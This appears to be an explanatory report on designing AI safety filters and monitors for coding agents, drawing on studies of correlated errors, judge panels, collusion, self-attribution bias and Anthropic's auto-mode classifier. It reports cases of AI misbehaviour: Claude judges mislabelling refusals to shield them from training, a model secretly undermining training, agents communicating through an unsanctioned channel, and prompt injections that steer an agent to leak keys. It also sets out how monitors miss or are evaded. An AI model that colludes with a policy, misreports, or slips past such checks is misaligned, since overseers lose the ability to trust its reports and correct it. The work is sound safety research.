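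Models share some errors because certain questions are hard for most of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data and found that accounting for each question's difficulty greatly reduced the estimated correlations between models, and turned some strongly positive ones slightly negative. Shared errors are just as dangerous to a filter whatever causes them, but the remedy may differ. If the agent and its reviewer both lack a fact, such as who uses a branch, giving the existing reviewer access to the branch's history would help more than switching to another developer's model.

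### What a different model family changes

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways, by the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and by the output of a probe trained on its activations. They trained one type of probe using the average activations for true and false claims, and another using logistic regression, a standard method of fitting a classifier.

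| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, averaging probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, averaging probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families clearly reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Under the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a modest reduction in ρ lowered the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking whether its members have different developers.

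The table's comparison is slightly unfair to cross-family pairs because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving out those two models removed the difference in accuracy. Without them, the averaging probes still showed a drop from 9.8% to 8.9%, but the logistic probes showed no difference.

Other studies also found small family effects. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the average error correlation among 15 models was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a broad mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

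### Probes are more accurate but no more independent

Reading activations with probes reduced shared errors more than changing the model family did. The models were biased towards answering "Yes", so Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each model's answers until the model accepted as many claims as its probe. The two models in a pair then both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their answers, while their averaging probes both accepted 9.1%.

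Almost all of this gain came from higher accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. Logistic probes also reduced shared errors, although the correlation between their errors was 0.12 higher than for the answers.

Training both probes in a pair on the same examples seems to explain little of their shared error. When the researchers trained them on separate halves of the data instead, the correlation fell by about 0.04 for logistic probes and stayed almost unchanged for the others, and neither kind of pair shared noticeably fewer errors. The comparison between the probes and the models' answers still favours the probes in one respect, because only the probes learned from labelled examples. It also concerns probes on two different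 models, so it does not show how well a probe on the policy's own activations would work as its filter.

### Detecting shared errors without knowing the truth

Measuring p₁, p₂ and ρ requires claims that someone has verified as true or false, and a company may have few of these for its agent's real work. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no verified claims. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error.

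Suppose the models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check certifies a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both models do this, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabelled verdicts can certify a shared error rate above 6%.

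In their experiments, the check caught between 71% and 98% of the errors that models' answers shared, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the bias towards "Yes", which led models to accept both claims. With the adjusted thresholds, the check caught between 30% and 78%. For the averaging probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair, it caught as few as 5% on one dataset. Training a reviewer to be consistent may therefore reduce the number of shared errors the check catches without reducing the actual number.

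The check is also harder to apply to commands than to arithmetic. The opposite of "this deletion affects nobody else" is easy to write, but the opposite of "this command is acceptable" may depend on what the user meant. If a claim and its supposed opposite are both true or both false, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

A designer who distrusts any single reviewer might use a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

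A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose each of k judges has the same error variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18 *effective votes*. Five judges with the same correlation would provide 1.95. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

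The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families did not help either, since those judges provided only 1.93 effective votes. The three most correlated pairs were all judges from different families, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, so it is weak evidence about how much being from the same family affects correlation.

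Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less correlation in a panel of ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, or about 3.5 effective votes. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, not their accuracy, so this panel is not necessarily better than Kohli's. The study's comparisons with newer commercial models show the difference between overlap and accuracy. The three frontier models below were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the mixed panel also included three Gemini models. RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are collections of response pairs with known preferences.

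| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| Three frontier models | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three frontier models had an error correlation of 0.56 even though they came from different companies, but their panel was still far better than the open-weight panel. The more diverse mixed panel more than doubled the number of effective votes but did no better than the three frontier models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had lost most of their accuracy advantage, the mixed panel did best. However, the panels differed by only a few points on 300 pairs, which could be due to chance.

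A safety filter also does not have to follow the majority of its monitors. If any monitor can block an action, a dangerous one gets through only when all of them miss it, and a designer can't work out how often that happens from the average correlation between pairs. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all dangerous actions. In one arrangement, either none or exactly two of them miss a given action, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In another, either exactly one or all three miss it, and the four patterns are again equally likely. Any two monitors err independently in both arrangements, but dangerous actions never get past all three in the first and do so a quarter of the time in the second.

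Chen found that all 67 models in a large comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their average correlation. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain.

### From fixed claims to another model's work

In most of these experiments, two models judged the same material, which neither had produced. A filter judges an action that the policy has chosen. The policy may have chosen it because of a mistaken assumption, and a filter that shares the assumption may also find the action reasonable. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate more in this setting, which they did not test. Models can also be especially lenient towards their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), every model tested accepted its own wrong answers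 more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when the author was hidden.

Studies in which models check generated work give somewhat more support for using a different model as the checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions across nine benchmarks. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than all of the solver's solutions. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own solutions. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

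These gains may overstate the value of using a checker from a different model family. A strong model has fewer errors to remove from its own solutions than from a weaker model's. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, so some of their cross-family pairs were closely related models. The problems also had definite right answers, unlike a judgement about whether a colleague still needs a branch.

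*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary code review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52% on nearly the same material, and the difference between 52% and 56.7% could be chance, so much of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another developer, had no advantage over same-model review. The experiment was small, an automatic matching rule scored it, and planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own.

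Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested monitors on code that another model had written, a setup closer to a real filter. Jha also found that a monitor's skill mattered more than its model family.

### When a different model is worth a loss of accuracy

A designer can use the formula to work out how much accuracy to give up for a different model. Suppose a coding agent accepts 10% of false claims about its commands. If a same-family reviewer has the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36 with the agent, both will accept 4.2% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.26, the average for different families, the reviewer could accept up to 14.7% of false claims before the shared rate reached 4.2%. In the fairer comparison, which leaves out the single-model families, the correlation fell only to 0.295, and the limit would be 13%. On these figures, changing families makes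 up for a reviewer error rate that is three to five percentage points higher.

A very different reviewer might justify a larger loss, but false interventions then become the main problem. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges on RewardBench. For example, a frontier policy that is wrong in 8% of cases could have as its checker either another frontier model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56, or an open-weight model that is wrong in 34% of cases, with a correlation of 0.07. Since each case has two possible answers, the checker objects whenever exactly one of the policy and the checker is wrong.

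| Checker | Policy errors caught | Policy errors missed | Objections to correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 3.2% of cases | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Open-weight model | 4.4% of cases | 3.6% | 30.4% |

The weaker model catches more of the policy's errors because it fails on different cases, but it also flags almost ten times as many correct choices. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different pairs of models, but they show why counting only shared errors can favour a poor filter. If each flag blocks a command, the weaker checker would make the agent almost unusable, but if a flag only sends the command to a stronger reviewer, the extra catches might justify the extra reviews.

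A designer should therefore accept a less accurate model only if it misses fewer of the policy's own dangerous actions in tests and its extra false interventions are acceptable. If the budget allows two reviewers, the designer can keep the more accurate model and add a different one. As long as either can block a command and the first reviewer's judgement stays the same, the second cannot increase the number of misses, so the designer only has to weigh its extra catches against its cost and false interventions.

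## Collusion between a policy and its filter

A language model used as a filter might detect a dangerous action and approve it anyway. This is *collusion* if the filter does so because it favours the policy or coordinates with it. Comparing reviewers by accuracy and correlation does not account for collusion, because it assumes that every reviewer reports what it finds. Collusion is therefore a separate reason to choose a filter model unrelated to the policy, even if related models rarely make the same mistakes.

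### Four reasons for a wrong approval

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that will delete a branch a team still uses, and the reviewing model approves it. The remedy depends on why the reviewer approved the command, which the approval alone doesn't reveal.

| Cause | Example | Does the reviewer think the command is dangerous? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weakness | A long script hides the deletion, and the reviewer cannot follow it | No | A more capable reviewer |
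| Correlated error | Agent and reviewer both assume that a branch with one user's name on it belongs to that user alone | No | Facts about who uses the branch, or a reviewer with different habits |
| Persuasion | The agent writes that the team has agreed to the deletion, and the reviewer believes it | Not after reading the note | Withholding the agent's explanations |
| Collusion | The reviewer works out that the team will lose its work, and approves because it wants the agent to succeed | Yes | A reviewer without that motive |

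Making a colluding reviewer more capable or better informed does not make it safer. Collusion also makes test results less useful, because a colluding reviewer could pass every test and fail only when failing would advance the policy's objective. Mistakes made without collusion tend to recur on similar test cases, so engineers can find and count them.

To identify collusion, researchers need evidence of what the monitor recognised. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to cover for several kinds of misbehaviour, including advice that sabotages safety research. Some of the sabotage was so hard to spot that the original models, before this training, approved 71% to 79% of it. The researchers therefore counted an approval of sabotage as collusion only if the monitor's written reasoning had identified the sabotage. This rule misses collusion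 when a monitor recognises sabotage but doesn't write that down. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning fully shows how it reasons.

### The argument for an unrelated filter

- **C1.** The policy may pursue an aim that its overseers forbid.
- **C2.** A filter built from the same model may share that aim.
- **C3.** The filter can recognise the policy's work as that of its own model, or the policy can send it a signal.
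- **C4.** A filter that shares the aim and recognises the policy will approve actions that it knows to be dangerous.
- **C5.** So the filter should come from a model unrelated to the policy.

The argument does not require collusion to be likely, only likely enough to matter given the harm it could do.

Simulations give some support to C1. In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training procedure and secretly undermined it instead of refusing to help. The researchers were searching for such failures, so the case shows that they can happen but not how often in real use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concludes that the company's own Claude Mythos Preview model probably has no dangerous and consistent goals, although it will sometimes take actions it shouldn't to finish a difficult task.

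Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on C2. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons, for example because the work would have supported a surveillance system. Sonnet and other models then had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that transcripts with this label would help to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the false label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers.

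The warning caused much of this. When the researchers reversed it, so that the false label would discourage refusals, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 86% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 74% to 3%. In some of the written reasoning, a judge acknowledged that Sonnet had refused and then chose the false label to protect the refusal. The judges did this without any signal from Sonnet or agreement with it, because they already approved of the refusal. Four of the five judges were Claude models other than Sonnet 4.6, so choosing a different model from the same developer may not prevent a shared aim.

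The comparison between developers is unfair because the researchers chose topics on which Claude models tend to have strong views. Other models might protect other behaviour. Clearer instructions helped a great deal. A stricter definition of non-compliance cut the Claude models' rates to between 7% and 23%, and several often declined to give any label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, some still gave the false label, in up to 27% of calls. A developer that relies on a judge needs it to report refusals like Sonnet's accurately or openly decline, even though many people would sympathise with those refusals.

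The evidence for C3 is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could pick out their own writing. They rarely did better than chance, and only four ever named themselves as the author. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that disagree. In one, models had some ability to recognise their own text and became very good at it after training, while in another they picked whichever answer they thought best. Models may also register the origin of a text without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's output becomes markedly more predictable when its input comes from the model itself. Even without recognising the writing, a reviewer might infer who the agent is from its instructions if a company always pairs its coding agent with a reviewer made from the same model.

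Two copies run separately may still pass signals to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluator carried out with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Designers therefore need to verify isolation, not assume it. The finding does not show that a filter colluded with a policy, because the agents were working on their own tasks, not checking one another, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators faced the same-model problem themselves when they analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had misled them.

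Anthropic looked for collusion among the Claude models that graded and monitored Mythos Preview, and considers it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose without relying on the models' scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed, and no signs of deliberate tampering. They also simulated situations in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. But the simulations were few and probably not very realistic, and the researchers relied largely on another Claude model to grade them.

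In Lynch and colleagues' later experiment, Mythos Preview had the highest rate of false labels. The two results are compatible if a monitor reports behaviour it considers wrong and protects behaviour it considers right. Such a filter could collude without any hidden plan whenever it shares the policy's values and those values conflict with the overseers' instructions.

### What blindness and a different model each remove

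Blindness weakens only C3. A filter that doesn't receive the policy's explanations can't find a signal in them, and has less text to recognise the author by. But it still reads the proposed action, which could also carry a signal. Blindness does nothing about C2, because it doesn't change the filter's training, which is where a shared aim comes from. If Lynch and colleagues had hidden Sonnet's reasons from the judges, the judges would still have known that it refused.

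Removing C2 requires a different model, and that model must have different preferences, not just a different name. A different model also can't recognise the policy's work as its own. A signal from the policy then achieves little, because a filter that doesn't share the policy's aim has no reason to act on it. The policy would have to deceive or persuade the filter instead.

Neither measure removes C1. A policy with a forbidden aim still has that aim when its filter is unrelated and blind, and it may still find actions whose danger an honest filter can't recognise. Two unrelated models may also still favour the same outcome. The judges from other developers gave some false labels too, although Lynch and colleagues' results suggest that the stated consequence affected their labels much less.

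A developer could also retrain a copy to report honestly. Rivera and colleagues retrained their colluding monitors on honest reviews of one kind of misbehaviour. This removed nearly all collusion on that kind of misbehaviour and much of it on other kinds. A developer that tested only the kind it had caught would think it had removed nearly all the collusion. Because the researchers had trained the collusion into the monitors, the results may not apply to collusion that arises by itself.

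Whether the filter model is related to the policy matters only for dangers that take judgement to detect. A sandbox can handle the others, and it has no aims to share with the policy.

### Trust against ability

*AI control* is a field of research on getting useful work from AI models that may be working against their developers. Rivera and colleagues describe its basic trade-off. A weaker model that developers trust not to collude can monitor a stronger, untrusted policy, but the policy may do things the weaker model cannot evaluate. A second copy of the policy can follow the work better, but it may cover for the first.

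One reason to trust a weaker model is that it would struggle to hide a forbidden aim. Anthropic argues that models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide such aims across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared. The company uses Opus 4.6 to monitor most of its staff's use of the more capable Mythos Preview, although this monitor reviews actions afterwards rather than blocking them. However, a model too weak to hide a plan can still share the policy's values. Opus 4.6 gave the false label in 62% of calls in Lynch and colleagues' experiment.

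An invented example shows what the choice of filter depends on. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year. A filter made from the same model misses 10 of them, and a weaker, trusted filter misses 30. There is also a 1% chance that the agent has a forbidden aim, in which case it attempts 100 deliberately harmful actions as well. The filter made from the same model shares the aim and lets all 100 through. The trusted filter misses 50, because deliberate harm is harder to spot than a mistake.

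| Filter | Mistakes missed | Deliberate actions missed if the agent has the aim | Deliberate actions missed on average (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Weaker trusted model | 30 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Both, and either can block | at most 10 | at most 50 | at most 0.5 |

The copy has far fewer expected misses a year than the trusted model (11 against 30.5), but deliberate actions may do more damage than mistakes. If each deliberate action does k times as much harm as a mistake, the expected harm is 10 + k with the copy and 30 + 0.5k with the trusted model. The two are equal at k = 40, and the copy is the better filter when k is lower. For example, the expected harm at k = 10 is 20 with the copy and 35 with the trusted model, while at k = 100 it is 110 with the copy and 80 with the trusted model.

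The break-even point is sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of a forbidden aim is 0.1% instead of 1%, k has to exceed 400 before the trusted model is the better choice. If the trusted model is weak enough to miss 90 of the 100 deliberate actions, k has to exceed 200. The probability in C2 matters as much. If the copy has only an even chance of sharing the agent's aim, and misses 10% of deliberate actions when it doesn't share it, it misses 55 on average, compared with the trusted model's 50, and the break-even point rises from 40 to 400.

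Using both filters gives the lowest expected harm at any value of k (at most 60 at k = 100), but it requires a second reviewer.

### Leniency without intent

A filter can also be too lenient towards its own model's work even if it isn't pursuing any aim. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four coding and tool-use datasets. The models rated how correct or risky an action was, and the researchers varied how they presented the action. In the baseline, a model received the action in a new conversation, as material from a user. In the *same-turn* format, it produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the *previous-turn* format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier response, and the model rated it in reply to a follow-up question.

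One dataset consisted of real software problems with tests that showed whether a proposed patch worked. The researchers measured how often a model gave the higher rating to the working patch in a random pair of its own patches, one working and one failing. Random ratings would score 0.5. The model scored 0.99 when it rated its patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

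The models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, and the failing patches are the ones a filter most needs to catch. In another test, instructions planted in the code had led the models to write insecure patches, and in one setting the bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the same leak appeared as the model's own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

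Telling a model who had written an insecure patch had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers presented the patch in a new conversation and attributed it to either the model itself or another model, the average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten. This limits what developers can learn from tests that rely on such statements. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for their own outputs when told that they were grading them. This is reassuring about open favouritism, but a model could pass that test and still be lenient when the conversation implies that it has just taken the action itself.

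This bias changes the model's judgement of the danger itself, so it is not quite collusion as defined above. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate scheming, but the consequence is similar, because a monitor is more lenient toward its own actions. Developers therefore can't rule out this leniency by showing that a model has no hidden aims, or infer hidden aims from the leniency. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

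### Why tests on fixed examples hide the bias

Developers often test a monitor on stored good and bad actions produced by people or other models, which is convenient because they can give every monitor the same examples with known answers. But the bias is strongest when the monitor itself produced the action. In the patch experiment, the same-turn and previous-turn formats both scored 0.99 when the patches came from another model. A developer who tested either format on those patches would expect 0.99 but get about 0.9 when the agent reviews its own work.

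The developer would probably also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose failing patches in the stored collection receive ratings around 4 out of 10, so the developer blocks everything below 5. If the model rates its own failing patches around 6, the filter lets most of them through. A reliable test has to use actions the model has just generated, in the format the product will use. Stored examples do sometimes reveal the problem, as they did in a set of scenarios about scam emails and fake system warnings.

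A bias of this kind has a simple remedy. The developer copies the action and the relevant history into a fresh context, where the same model judges the action as someone else's proposal. This needs no second model or retraining, but it takes some extra computation because a fresh context can't reuse the model's stored processing of the conversation, as a follow-up question can. The fresh context removes the leniency that comes from having just produced the action. It does little about errors or aims that the two copies share, because the model's knowledge, habits and values are unchanged.

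## Filters that see actions but not the policy's reasoning

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code doesn't see the model's reasoning, and it judges commands in a fresh context, which weakens self-attribution bias. Auto mode is a good test of hiding reasoning from a filter because Anthropic has published its error rates and compared it with other designs, and outside researchers have tested it. It also affects many people. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283.

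Anthropic built auto mode because people who face constant permission requests stop reading them closely. Users approved 93% of requests. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, while a classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations it issues). The software removes the agent's own messages, its descriptions of commands, and the results the commands return. The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command would really do, and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

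### Persuasion and planted instructions

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a wrong decision, for example by writing that the user approved a deletion earlier. An honest but mistaken agent could mislead the classifier in the same way.

The main reason to hide tool results from the classifier is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to comply. The classifier never receives the file, so the text cannot mislead it. The classifier can still block the command, because the user never asked the agent to send keys to an outside address.

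A separate detector also scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09% without permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack that worked in three of five runs.

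Hiding tool results can deprive the classifier of information it needs to judge an action. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", the agent may look up the running jobs and cancel one called abc123. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent got that name from the list or made it up, and it may not be able to tell whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

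Tool results mostly describe the world rather than the policy. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few such facts, including the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Blind to the policy but not to the user

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results. This made it worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic's engineers think a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. They gave no figures for this comparison, and because they added the messages and results together, it's unclear which of them made the classifier worse.

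The other design gave the classifier only the commands. It had the fewest misses, but it blocked commands that users had clearly asked for. Overwriting a branch's history is routine if the user requested it but destructive if the agent decided on it alone. A filter that doesn't receive the user's messages has to treat both cases the same way.

Blindness to the policy is therefore different from blindness to the user's intent. The case for blind filters depends on the action and the state of the world being enough to judge the danger. For a coding agent, this is plausible only if the state of the world includes what the user has permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether filters account for permission by placing each of fifty operations in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it. A filter that judged only the operation would give the same answer in all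 four contexts and be wrong in two.

The user's messages carry so much weight that they become a weak point. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much access various defences leave open. To record auto mode's verdicts on particular calls, the study needed Claude Code to propose them. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to propose them was in the user's message, so the study had to put the instruction in the system prompt, the background instructions that come before the conversation.

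The policy's words can also reach the classifier in place of a user's message. When a coding agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would, so a task that the first agent invented looks like one the user requested. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with the real user's messages.

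Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were also errors about consent. The classifier had usually recognised the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but had mistaken something the user said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which did not authorise it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix such errors by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

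### What the second stage buys and costs

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second receives the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

| | False interventions, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
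|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. It therefore removes false interventions but can never remove a miss.

Suppose an agent takes 200 checked actions, all harmless. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of them, or 17 on average, and both stages together would block 0.4%, or 0.8 on average. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks occurred at random, about a quarter of these sessions would reach 20 with the first stage alone. With both stages, about 45% of sessions would have no false blocks.

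If one of the 200 actions is dangerous, the second stage raises the chance of missing it from 6.6% to 17%, which adds about one miss every ten sessions. It also prevents about 16 false interventions per session, or roughly 155 for each extra miss. That may be a good trade if a false intervention makes the agent retry once and a miss takes an hour to repair, but a bad one if the miss deletes a production database.

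If ten of the 200 actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent only about 15 false interventions for each extra miss. The designer of a blind filter therefore still needs to estimate how often the policy misbehaves before deciding how strict to make the filter.

The 17% figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

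### Auto mode and human approvers

A miss rate of 17% is less alarming when the alternative is ordinary human approval, which stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode in a comparison Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software altered one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

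Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers caught (6 of 143) and 12% of those that testers approved (110 of 910), so the two tended to fail on the same cases. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the number of misses only from 116, with auto mode alone, to 110.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In this flagged group, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

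### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Each asked the agent to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete *artifacts*, the files that builds and experiments leave behind. The agent carried out or attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond the permitted scope.

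Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying counts. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Combined with Ji and colleagues' percentages, these counts show that 51 of the 115 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier allowed the other 64, or 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it checked, and blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it checked.

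Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates to the different workloads. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In the stress test, permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side, and the only unusual thing about a forbidden command was whose branch or job it affected. Auto mode missed more out-of-scope actions when the agent aimed more precisely at a single wrong target, with a miss rate of 94.4% on the narrowest tasks and 77.6% on the broadest. The 17% and 81% figures come from the same filter on two different mixes of dangerous actions, so neither is its general miss rate.

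In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex had the highest rate even though its checker also reads tool results and can look things up.

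Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the researchers examined, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old artifacts from a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own. No checker could have found that rule by reading more carefully, but a cautious one could still have blocked the action and asked. This is roughly what Anthropic's instruction about unauthorised choices requires.

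When Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating its permitted scope, the three checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False interventions also fell, in Claude Code's case from 42% to 2%. They also tested nine language models on the same actions under a common procedure, varying both the scope statement and the information about the targets.

| What the checker received | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated |
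|---|---|---|
| User's request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's owner and status | 59% | 1% |

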